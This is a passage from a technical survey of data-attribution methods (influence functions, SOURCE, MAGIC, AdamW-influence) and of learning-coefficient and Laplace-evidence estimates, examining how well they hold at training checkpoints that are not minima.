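- The step sizes have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
- The weights and the response r_t stay bounded.
- The weights converge to local minima, and nearby gradient-flow paths do so quickly enough.
- The non-zero curvatures at those minima stay above some positive value, and the example's gradient has no component along flat directions.

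A step size proportional to 1/t satisfies the second condition, but a constant step size doesn't. A schedule that ends after a fixed number of steps also fails it, because its step sizes have a finite sum. The theorem therefore describes an infinite run and gives no error bound for a finite one.

In a regression experiment, the correlation between the unrolled and influence-function predictions reached about 90% late in training, and smaller steps gave closer agreement. The component along flat directions made almost no difference to the predictions. This experiment only compared two estimates, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues also retrained networks on part of the data and found that their outputs were closer to the unrolled predictions than to the original networks' outputs.

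The approach is called distributional because it predicts how removing data changes the distribution of outcomes across random initialisations and batch orders. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A method that scores only the average effect would overlook the second example.

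A second theorem leaves out the training steps and assumes that the final weights follow a distribution proportional to exp(−βL), where β now multiplies the average loss. It shows that influence functions give the best small shift of that distribution as β goes to infinity. In that limit all the probability lies at global minima, so this derivation also depends on the network being at a minimum.

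### Storing the path

Running the recursion backwards is more efficient for a single test question. It starts with the question's gradient at the final weights and multiplies this vector by (I − ηH_t) for each step in reverse order. At each step, the vector's dot product with a training example's gradient gives that example's contribution. One backward pass scores every training example, but it needs the weights from every step. For a model with a billion weights at two bytes each, storing the weights from 100,000 steps would take 200 terabytes.

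Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced this method, now called SGD-influence, in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. They used it to suggest harmful training examples for a person to inspect, and removing the suggested examples improved models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) reduced how much data the method stores. According to Bae, Lin and colleagues, the largest network anyone had unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 weights. For larger networks, researchers unrolled only the last epoch, which misses the effect of earlier examples.

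Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid storing old weights by updating r_t during training, but they need a separate vector as large as the network for each example or group they want to remove.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, store a vector for every use of a training example. This data value embedding is the example's gradient after all later updates have acted on it:

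η_t(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})∇ℓ(z, w_t)

Once the embeddings exist, scoring a new test question takes one dot product per training example. Computing the embeddings exactly would require a full-size gradient for every example at every step, so Wang, Song and colleagues store compressed gradients. They estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular step and then repeating the rest of the run, which is a narrower target than ordinary retraining. Two identical documents can therefore have different scores, whereas the influence formula always gives them the same score.

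They replace each Hessian with a sum of products of the examples' gradients, which lets them compute the embeddings from the last step to the first. They call this the Gauss–Newton approximation, but away from a minimum it can differ considerably from the Gauss–Newton matrix. In the model with two targets, the true curvature is 1 everywhere. At w = 3 the two squared gradients are 9 and 1, so the approximation gives their average, 5.

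Wang, Song and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights. Estimated influence was high very briefly at the start of training, then low for a long time, and it rose again towards the end. Selecting training data only during the early and late periods improved the model about as much as selecting it throughout. This supports the general pattern but doesn't test the scores of individual examples.

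### SOURCE: unrolling a few segments

Bae, Lin and colleagues avoid storing every step by dividing training into segments. Within each segment, their method, SOURCE, treats the average Hessian H̄ and the example's average gradient ḡ as constant. A segment with K steps then contributes

(1/n)H̄⁻¹[I − exp(−ηKH̄)]ḡ

to the change in weights from removing the example. Each later segment multiplies this contribution by its own exp(−ηKH̄). If ηK = 50, one later segment multiplies a change by about 0.007 along a direction with curvature 0.1, and by 0.95 along one with curvature 0.001. Later training therefore erases an early example's effect along steep directions and preserves it along nearly flat ones.

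The main experiments use six checkpoints, usually divided into three segments. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same curvature approximation, because it repeats the calculation at every checkpoint. A faster version averages the weights within each segment and takes about three times as much computation as influence functions. Both versions need the checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps.

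To test the scores, Bae, Lin and colleagues retrained each network on 100 random halves of its data, several times per half. They then computed the rank correlation between the predicted outcome for each half and the actual outcome averaged over its retraining runs. The table gives results for a small network on FashionMNIST.

| Method | Scores from one run | Scores averaged over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
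| TracIn (sum of gradient dot products at six checkpoints) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra (unrolling with the Hessian set to zero) | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Influence functions at the final weights | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Following the training path without curvature gave worse results than using the final weights with curvature. Averaging influence functions over ten runs helped almost as much as switching to SOURCE, which suggests that randomness between runs caused much of the original error.

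Part of SOURCE's advantage may also come from damping. The influence functions in this comparison used damping of 10⁻⁸, whereas the learning rate, momentum and number of steps imply a value of about 0.005 for each SOURCE segment. In earlier tests, changing the damping alone could greatly improve influence scores. A comparison with well-tuned damping would show more clearly how much the extra checkpoints help.

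SOURCE also had an advantage when training stopped early. Bae, Lin and colleagues trained networks for only three epochs on two datasets with corrupted targets or labels. SOURCE scored highest on both, and influence functions scored below TracIn, although they had done better after longer training.

Their most direct test of non-convergence uses linear and logistic regression, whose losses are convex, so the retrained models can't end up in different basins. After three epochs, SOURCE predicted retraining better than influence functions did, but the difference shrank as training continued. The correlations were high when they compared influence functions computed at the exact minimum with exact minima for the reduced datasets. Early stopping can therefore make influence functions inaccurate even without the other complications of neural networks, though the damping may explain some of the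 difference here too.

SOURCE can also separate stages of training. In two experiments, networks trained first on some kinds of images and then on another kind. SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage images better than methods that pooled both datasets. However, Bae, Lin and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change too quickly within a segment when pre-training large transformers. Using more segments would help but require more computation.

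### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through the entire training run without approximating the Hessian or averaging over segments. Its REPLAY algorithm avoids keeping every intermediate state in memory. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to choose demonstrations for imitation learning.

They also fix the initial weights and batch order, so any difference between the original and retrained networks comes from the data. They removed random 1% subsets of the training data and compared the predicted and actual test losses by rank correlation. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached a correlation of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

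These correlations can't be compared directly with SOURCE's, because Bae, Lin and colleagues removed much more of the data (half) and averaged over random seeds rather than using one fixed seed. Fixing the seed also puts the existing methods at a disadvantage, because they predict the average effect over many possible runs. Still, MAGIC's results are strong evidence that a first-order prediction can be accurate without assuming that training reached a minimum.

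MAGIC requires a training procedure whose results change smoothly with the data weights. Doubling a small change in an example's weight, for instance, should roughly double its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition but can often be made smooth. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also treats these modifications as necessary for derivatives through training to predict a model's behaviour. MAGIC's accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily extend to a finished checkpoint trained with an unmodified procedure.

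The other limitation is that each test question requires its own replay, which takes an amount of computation comparable to training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by starting each one from a weighted sum of several questions' gradients. It pairs this with a forward pass and estimates the individual scores from a few such sums. On a ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights, the paper's methods outperformed other ways of using the same number of replays.

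### Using the right optimiser formula

The SGD-influence recursion assumes plain gradient steps, but most language models are trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. Removing an example changes both averages, which also affects later updates.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derive a recursion called AdamW-influence that tracks changes in the weights and in both of AdamW's moving averages. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. They tested it by removing an example from one step, repeating the rest of the run and comparing the actual changes in loss with the predictions. The table gives rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

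| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| MLP, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that using the wrong optimiser formula is the main avoidable mismatch between the calculation and the training procedure. The training log records the batches and the learning-rate schedule, and errors from numerical precision were small. In a control experiment, they trained the MNIST MLP with plain SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³. The SGD formula then reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula 0.047, so the gains in the table come from matching the optimiser.

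### High learning rates and long paths

The correct optimiser formula still gives a correlation of only 0.205 for the MNIST MLP at the higher learning rate. To see why a first-order method can fail there, let x be the gap between the original run and the run without the example, along a single direction. The difference between their gradients is approximately

hx + ½cx²

where h is the curvature and c is the rate at which the curvature changes. Unrolling keeps the first term and drops the second, so each step adds an error of about ½ηcx². Later steps carry this error forward along with the gap.

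In a short SGD run, the gap x is roughly proportional to the learning rate η, so making η ten times larger makes the gap about ten times larger and the error added at each step about a thousand times larger. Errors also accumulate more over a longer path, especially where the two runs diverge. If the gap grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps, and its square is almost 14,000 times as large. AdamW adds another source of error because it divides by the square root of an average, which isn't linear in the gradients.

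For GPT-2, Deng and colleagues doubled the number of text blocks from 512 to 1,024, which also doubled the number of steps. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at 10⁻⁵. On the MNIST networks, when very few steps remained, AdamW-influence ranked examples almost perfectly at every learning rate tested.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but other parts of their method may contribute. Their calculation replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, as data value embeddings do, so it can't represent negative curvature. To save memory, they also use only random subsets of the weights for every model except the MLP. MAGIC avoids both of these approximations, and its smoothness requirement keeps the terms dropped by the first-order approximation small. Its high correlations are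 therefore compatible with the failures here.

Deng and colleagues derive an estimate of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. For the two MNIST networks, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so it could help identify unreliable scores. They also used predictions over fewer steps to choose data during training. On MNIST, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

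### Finding documents that taught a known fact

Methods that follow the training path can still miss most of the relevant documents. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents could have taught it each fact. In one task, each fact specified the constant output of a new function. SOURCE and TracIn always found less than 35% of the relevant documents. An influence function computed at the final weights found 70% when there was one document per fact, and 45% when there were 50.

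Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two choices the methods share. The methods average over a whole document, which hides the few words that contain the fact, and they use the cross-entropy gradient, which almost vanishes for words the model already predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues changed the loss used for the gradients and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document. With these changes, a version of TracIn and a simple gradient dot product each found nearly all the relevant documents in this task. The main problem here was how the methods scored text, so accounting for the training steps more accurately would not have fixed it.

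## Tests of Laplace evidence and learning-coefficient estimates

Researchers can check an influence score by retraining the network without the example. They can't check Laplace evidence or a local learning coefficient (LLC) as directly, because nobody knows the true value of either for an ordinary trained network. Tests of the evidence instead measure the quality of the error bars it leads to. Tests of LLC estimates mostly use special weights where theory gives the exact value. Nearly all of these weights are stationary points, where the gradient is zero, so the problems caused by a nonzero gradient don't arise.

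### Error bars with and without the refit

Antorán and colleagues correct the evidence by refitting the linearised model before choosing the prior strength. They tested this on five kinds of digit classifier with up to 46,000 weights, which were small enough for them to use the full Gauss–Newton matrix. They also tested it on two versions of ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, which were too large for this, so they used a standard approximation to the matrix.

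The methods differ only in their error bars. The score is the average negative log-probability of the correct label on test data, so lower is better. The table gives averages over five random seeds. "One prior" means a single prior strength for all the weights, and "separate priors" means a separate strength for each layer, the remedy for normalisation layers.

| Network | Standard, one prior | Standard, separate priors | Refitted, one prior | Refitted, separate priors |
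|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits as point clouds | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.162 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.253 | 0.205 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.083 | 0.066 |
| Pre-activation ResNet, MNIST | 0.220 | 0.239 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| ResNet without normalisation, MNIST | 0.153 | 0.200 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
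| ResNet-50 without normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

The two problems are easiest to tell apart in the two networks without normalisation layers. Their losses can have a minimum, yet the refit still improves the score a great deal. In the transformer, by contrast, separate priors alone bring the score to 0.162, and the refit does not improve it further. In the other normalised networks, most of the gain comes from the refit, and separate priors help only a little or make the score worse.

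A further experiment, on a network with 2,600 weights, confirmed the derivation for normalisation layers. Rescaling the normalised weights changed the error bars with one shared prior but not with separate priors.

The standard evidence fails because it favours too weak a prior, as expected from the derivation. In the ResNet with normalisation, refitting raised the selected prior strengths roughly a hundredfold. Recomputing the Gauss–Newton matrix at the refitted weights made almost no further difference, which supports computing it only at the checkpoint.

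These scores don't show that the refitted evidence is closer to the network's true evidence. An accurate classifier usually scores better when its error bars shrink, so the test favours any method that strengthens the prior.

An image-reconstruction task gives more specific support. Antorán and colleagues trained a U-net, a type of image-to-image network, to recover ten handwritten characters from noisy projections, as in a medical scan. They trained it with a penalty on rough images, then replaced the penalty with a Gaussian prior on the weights, so even a fully converged network would have a non-zero gradient on the loss used for the evidence. With the standard evidence, the prior strength for most blocks of the network fell to zero on all ten images. With the refitted version, it converged to finite values, and in the example shown, the wide error bars coincided much more closely with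 the pixels the network got wrong.

### Longer training did not close the gap

Antorán and colleagues compared the error bars from the standard and refitted methods at several stages of training. The difference grew as training continued, both with normalisation layers, where no minimum exists, and without them. If unfinished training were the whole problem, the difference should have shrunk. The prior strengths chosen by the two methods also settled at different values.

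The method's design probably explains the result, which they call surprising. Training uses one fixed weight penalty, and the evidence calculation then sets a different one. A network that has converged perfectly under the first penalty has a non-zero gradient under the second. Without MacKay's retraining after each change of prior, longer training only brings the network closer to the minimum of the loss with the first penalty, not the loss used in the evidence calculation.

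The gain from refitting in the table includes the effect of changing the prior after training, so it doesn't isolate the damage done by early stopping.

### The refit has to converge too

In the experiments, the result of the refit depended on its starting point, even though the linearised model's loss has exactly one minimum for a fixed prior strength. With one prior, the convolutional network's refit scored 0.073 when started from zero and 0.211 when started from the network's own weights, not far below the standard method's 0.253.

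A second comparison suggests the same problem. Dropping the constant part of the linearised model, f(w) − Jw, gives a simpler model that is equivalent to the full one for fully normalised networks with an ordinary linear last layer. Yet it scored 0.016 on the MNIST ResNet with separate priors, against 0.066 for the full model. Antorán and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler model being easier to optimise, because the full model has to fit the network's residual errors, which resemble noise.

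So the refits in the table had probably not reached their minimum, and a more thorough refit might do better. The simpler model also scored better on the networks without normalisation, where it is not equivalent and no derivation justifies it. After refitting, a user can at least check whether the gradient of the linearised loss has vanished, which is easier to achieve than making the network's own gradient vanish.

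### Evidence computed during training

Some methods use the evidence before training has finished. Immer and colleagues (2021) updated the prior strength every few epochs, using the network's current weights. Antorán and colleagues call this objective "clearly biased" but don't test the correction on it, because each update linearises the network at a new point, whereas their refit keeps one set of features fixed.

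Immer and colleagues also reported that the online method worked poorly with normalisation layers, so they used networks without them. The table suggests that this solves only part of the problem. Removing normalisation reduced the standard method's score on ResNet-50 from 0.570 to 0.412 with one prior, but refitting reduced it further, to 0.249.

The online method has one advantage over a single calculation at the end because the network keeps training after each change of prior and can move towards the new minimum. *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* shows that the standard and corrected updates agree once both the weights and the prior have settled, but this result does not show how far a prior chosen partway through training can be from its final value.

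### Polygons with exact learning coefficients

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested LLC estimates on a small autoencoder that passes six inputs through two hidden units. Each input has a bias and two weights, and the weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. At many stationary points of the loss, the tips of these arrows form a regular polygon.

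For some of these polygons, counting the curved directions gives the LLC. The network has 18 parameters. At the hexagon, only rotating all six arrows together leaves the loss unchanged. The other 17 directions are curved and contribute ½ each, so the LLC is 8.5. At the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also move without affecting the loss, which adds three flat directions and lowers the LLC to 7.

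| Stationary point | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC | Standard deviation between chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias fixed at a positive value | 8.5 | 9.9 | 1.3 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 9.0 | 0.6 |

The estimates are between 6% and 17% too high, but they are correctly lower for the plain pentagon than for the other two polygons. Chen and colleagues ran ten sampling chains per polygon and discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the polygon itself. They chose the step size by hand so that most chains passed this test.

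This rule removes chains that move into another basin, but it selects chains by the quantity being measured. A chain can also pass because it has hardly moved. The smallest step size, used for some highly degenerate four-sided shapes, was 100 times smaller than the one for pentagons and hexagons. If each step adds noise with a variance equal to the step size, a weight with no force on it would drift only about 0.07 over the 10,000 steps of each chain. The exact LLCs of those four-sided shapes in the six-input model are unknown, so their estimates can't be checked.

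The selection rule could not be used for the study's training runs, because nobody knows in advance which stationary point a run will visit. Chen and colleagues used one step size for all 400 runs, 20 times the value that had worked for the pentagons. Estimates were negative at the plateaus with the highest loss, where chains moved to a lower-loss configuration. The loss was nearly level at these plateaus, so the negative values came mainly from escaping chains rather than a steep slope. The estimates were still in the correct order, with higher values at less degenerate points.

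On a clear slope, the 5% rule would discard almost every chain because the sampler's average position is downhill. The rule can therefore flag an unsuitable checkpoint, but it can't correct the estimate.

### Comparing samplers on deep linear networks

In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) construct minima of deep linear networks and calculate their exact LLC, whereas Furman and Lau had only a lower bound. Some of these minima have the smallest possible LLC, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Others are less degenerate, but calculating their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 weights.

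Five samplers were each started at a known minimum and run with a range of step sizes. Every sampler had an average error close to zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where it did so. Two adaptive versions, which rescale each weight's step using its past gradients as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also varied less between networks and more often ranked pairs of minima correctly.

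Degeneracy makes plain SGLD unstable. A gradient step on the loss w⁴ multiplies w by 1 − 4ηw², where η is the step size. If w is larger than 1/√(2η), each step overshoots by more than the last, and w diverges. A deep linear network with N layers has a loss of degree 2N in its weights, so its gradient can grow even faster. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD exclude such losses, and Hitchcock and Hoogland say that theory doesn't yet explain why the local estimates are good.

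Plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate minima and was accurate at the others, while the adaptive samplers overestimated it at the less degenerate ones. A change in the estimated LLC during training could therefore come partly from a change in the sampler's bias.

Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, it produces spikes in the loss and estimates far above d/2, the highest value an LLC can have in a network with d weights. The Adam version gets worse gradually, with no obvious warning.

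All of these runs started at a minimum of the expected loss, so they show how to sample well around a minimum. A better sampler would not correct an estimate made at a point where the gradient of the loss is nonzero.

### Two toy losses with an off-centre start

Cai tested several estimators on the losses u² and u²v², which both have an LLC of ½. Unlike the tests above, these runs started away from a stationary point, with every weight at 0.2 and the pull centred on that starting point. The pull was weak, with a radius of 2, and the inverse temperature t was 10,000.

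| Estimator | Loss u² | Loss u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, minus the true minimum | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss, minus the lowest noisy loss on the path | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance of the loss | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance with evaluation noise subtracted (SIVE) | 0.58 | 0.43 |

SIVE comes close to the first estimator without needing the true minimum. For u²v², the expected value at this temperature is about 0.43 rather than ½ because of the logarithmic factor in the volume formula. The standard estimator would subtract the loss at the starting point, which is 0.04 above the minimum for u² and 0.0016 above it for u²v². Because these differences are multiplied by t, it would have returned about −399 for u² and −16 for u²v².

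This success depended on the pull being weak. When Cai reduced the radius to 0.05 on u²v², both SIVE and the estimator that used the true minimum gave 1.73, more than three times the correct value.

### Estimates during training on MNIST

Cai then applied the estimators to checkpoints from ordinary training. The study trained five three-layer multilayer perceptrons on MNIST from different random starts, using plain SGD without weight decay for 100 epochs. The estimates at each checkpoint came from five sampling chains, with the radius set to the root-mean-square size of the checkpoint's weights. Agreement between the five networks shows that a pattern doesn't depend on the random seed, but all five share one small architecture and one easy task, so the pattern may not hold for other architectures or tasks.

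The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | Training loss | Standard estimate | Lowest loss on the path as reference | Lowest loss on the final path as reference | Variance | SIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 8 | 0.249 | −3 | 189 | 2,045 | 2,041 | 303 |
| 9 | 0.236 | 15 | 184 | 1,924 | 1,955 | 296 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
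| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

Dividing the standard estimate by t gives the difference between the sampler's average loss and the checkpoint's. At epoch 1, the sampler's average loss was about 0.48, which was 0.316 lower than the checkpoint's. Ordinary training had reached 0.44 by epoch 2, so the sampler had in effect continued the training.

The estimate turns positive between epochs 8 and 9, where the opposing effects of slope and curvature cancel. The network need not change in any special way at that point. The later rise from 15 to 373 may still come partly from a shrinking slope.

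Changing only the reference loss, to either of the other two references, reverses the trend, and the estimate falls from epoch 1 to epoch 40 and again to epoch 100. The curve that uses the final path mostly follows the training loss. At epoch 100 the lowest loss on the path was about 0.045, almost three times the checkpoint's own loss of 0.016, so no retained sample came close to the loss of the best weights already found.

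Even with 512 batches of 64 images averaged at every step, mini-batch noise made up 55.1% of the variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100. Because the noise changed during training, it also changed the shape of the curve. Between epochs 40 and 100, the raw variance fell by 242 but the noise contribution fell by 290, so the corrected value rose by 48. In all five networks, SIVE fell by 86–88%, reached a low point between epochs 37 and 49, then rose by 28–39%.

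### Radius and slope in the MNIST results

Cai repeated the measurements at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with four radii to see whether the fall and rise depended on the radius. SIVE fell between epochs 1 and 40 in all 20 combinations of network and radius and rose afterwards in 19, but the sizes of these changes varied widely. The last column of the table shows the change after subtracting the linear part of the loss (the gradient at the checkpoint times the displacement) from each sampled loss.

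| Radius, relative to the main runs | SIVE at epoch 40 | Change in variance, epochs 40–100 | Change in SIVE | Change in SIVE without the linear part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65 | −346 | +6 | −45 |
| 1 | 180 | −242 | +48 | −65 |
| 2 | 463 | −8 | +101 | −818 |
| 4 | 840 | +76 | +53 | −8,999 |

At epoch 40, an eightfold increase in radius raised SIVE about thirteenfold, whereas a true LLC would not depend on the radius. The samples' typical displacement stayed within about 1% of the radius, so the pull, rather than the loss, determined how far the sampler moved in most directions. The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the radius, because Cai kept the sampler's step size fixed, and the same step is coarser relative to a narrower region.

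Removing the linear part eliminates the late rise. The average change becomes negative at every radius, and only 3 of the 20 combinations still show an increase. The negative values are also imprecise, because the spread between networks is nearly as large as the average change, or larger.

For the main radius, Cai split the increase of 48 into three parts. The variance of the linear part fell by 167 and that of the remainder fell by 65, while the covariance term rose by 280. The late rise therefore comes entirely from the covariance between the linear part and the remainder, which makes it hard to interpret as a change in basin shape. This doesn't prove that the slope caused the rise, because the sampler still followed the full gradient. A cleaner test would run the chains again with the linear part removed from the sampler's loss as well.

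## Studies that apply these tools to real training checkpoints

On MNIST, whether the estimated learning coefficient rose or fell during training depended on the choice of reference loss. Researchers have drawn conclusions from similar curves for transformers and reinforcement-learning agents, and from influence scores for language models, at checkpoints that nobody has shown to be minima. Some conclusions, such as how complex a particular model is, require an accurate estimate. Those that rely only on how estimates rank, or on when an estimate changes during training, can still be correct when the error is large.

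### Stages in transformer training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small transformers. One has about 3 million weights and predicts text. The other has about 50,000 weights and does linear regression, predicting the next output of an unknown linear function from a sequence of its inputs and outputs. The researchers placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the models between boundaries.

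The language model's curve divided its training into five stages. Up to step 900, the model learned to predict each token from the one before it. By step 6,500, it had learned common short sequences and begun to use each token's position. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, some of its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) attended more to the preceding token, and the estimated LLC fell. By step 17,000, the model had formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage.

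The regression model also had five stages. It first learned the best prediction possible without the examples, then learned to use them. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated LLC fell, many weights in its last normalisation layer went to zero, and the model became less accurate on unusually large inputs.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima. They call it "quite surprising" that the estimator works far from a minimum, since one might expect the sampler to move downhill. They justify using it there by observing that the estimates are stable when the pull towards the checkpoint is strong enough. They also suggest that the checkpoint may be a stationary point of some function other than the expected loss, but leave this to future work.

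Stability is weak evidence here, because the settings suppress the effect of a slope. For the two-layer language model, the pull had strength γ = 100, ten times the top of the range that Lau and colleagues recommend. The inverse temperature t was about 22, because Hoogland and colleagues based it on the batch size instead of the dataset size. The estimate is t times the average change in loss, so if the loss averages 0.1 lower along the chain, the estimate is −2.2. With t = 4,600, as in an earlier example, the same drop would give −460.

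The same settings shrink curvature's contribution to the estimate. At a quadratic minimum, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute about 0.09 instead of ½. The values are therefore not strictly LLCs, even at a minimum, but the division into stages doesn't require true LLCs.

Hoogland and colleagues chose the sampler's settings through a search at the final checkpoints. They then tried them on some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work well at the end of training can produce diverging estimates earlier. They also recommend plotting the running estimate within each chain. This plot shows when a chain explodes, fails to settle or escapes to a better optimum, but it is less likely to show when a chain drifts slightly downhill and then settles.

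The timing of the stages also depends on choices such as the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Once these are fixed, the method finds boundaries automatically. In five training runs of each model, the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. This is good evidence that the curves track something reproducible about training, but repeating the runs can't show whether they track the shape of the basin or the size of the gradient, because either could follow the same course in every run.

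A comparison with the Hessian has the same ambiguity. In the regression model, the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues showed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the estimated LLC kept rising. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the LLC detects degeneracy that these Hessian measures miss, but a shrinking gradient would also raise the estimate while curvature fell. They plot the loss and the weight norm beside the LLC, but not the gradient norm.

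Long declines in the estimated learning coefficient late in training are easier to interpret. A shrinking gradient raises the estimate, so it can't explain the regression model's decline after step 40,000. The language model's brief decline before step 8,500 is harder to interpret, because the gradient may have grown while the model was learning a new mechanism.

A further test would separate the two explanations without extra training. When the pull dominates, a direction with curvature H and gradient component g contributes approximately

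tH/(2γ) − t²g²/γ

Doubling t doubles the curvature part and quadruples the slope part. Repeating the estimates at a second value of t would therefore indicate how much of a rise or fall in them comes from the slope, as long as the loss is close to quadratic in the region sampled.

### A general solution that training abandons

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use the LLC to explain why training can reach one solution and then leave it. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression problems drawn from a fixed set of tasks. A model can achieve the lowest loss on a finite set by memorising its tasks. Ridge regression is the best method when the supply of tasks is unlimited, and it also works on tasks the model has never seen. With an intermediate number of tasks, the models first approached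 ridge regression and then moved towards memorisation, while their loss on new tasks fell and then rose.

The explanation comes from a formula in singular learning theory. With n examples, the Bayesian posterior favours the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + LLC × log n

up to smaller terms. A simple but less accurate solution wins at first, and a complex but more accurate one wins once n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If the LLCs differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01, the change comes at about 19,800 examples. Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLCs of the competing solutions and report that the results support this account.

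The account holds only if the ridge solution has the lower LLC. Predicting when the switch happens would also require an accurate estimate of the difference between the two solutions' LLCs, and a way to convert training steps into n, but the theory doesn't include such a conversion.

A slope in the loss would bias this comparison in favour of the account, because it lowers the estimated LLC and makes the ridge solution look simpler than it is. A model that passes close to ridge regression on its way to a lower loss is probably not at a minimum. It is safer to measure the ridge solution in a fully trained model from the run with unlimited tasks, because ridge regression is optimal there.

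### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to agents that learn from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, which is the gap between the best possible expected reward and the expected reward under the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions). The theory suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

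They tested this on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese is often in the top-left corner but can be anywhere. In a typical training run, the mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese when it lay on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly constant during each phase and dropped sharply between phases, while the estimated LLC rose. Over 25 training runs, the LLC estimates for the three phases averaged 28, 126 and 329, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85.

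Elliott and colleagues interpret each plateau as a region around a local minimum of the regret. A plateau alone doesn't establish this, because regret also stays nearly constant on a gentle slope or near a saddle. The interpretation is doubtful for the first phase. When the cheese is directly above the mouse, moving up slightly more often raises the expected reward in proportion to the change, so this policy isn't at a minimum among all possible policies. The network's weights could still be at a stationary point if no small change to them made the network respond correctly to the cheese's position, but a saddle would fit that description better than a minimum.

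For a minimum that isn't global, the formula for the posterior also requires a bound on the variance of the regret estimates. Elliott and colleagues say that this bound must be verified for degenerate minima. The two intermediate phases would be minima of this kind.

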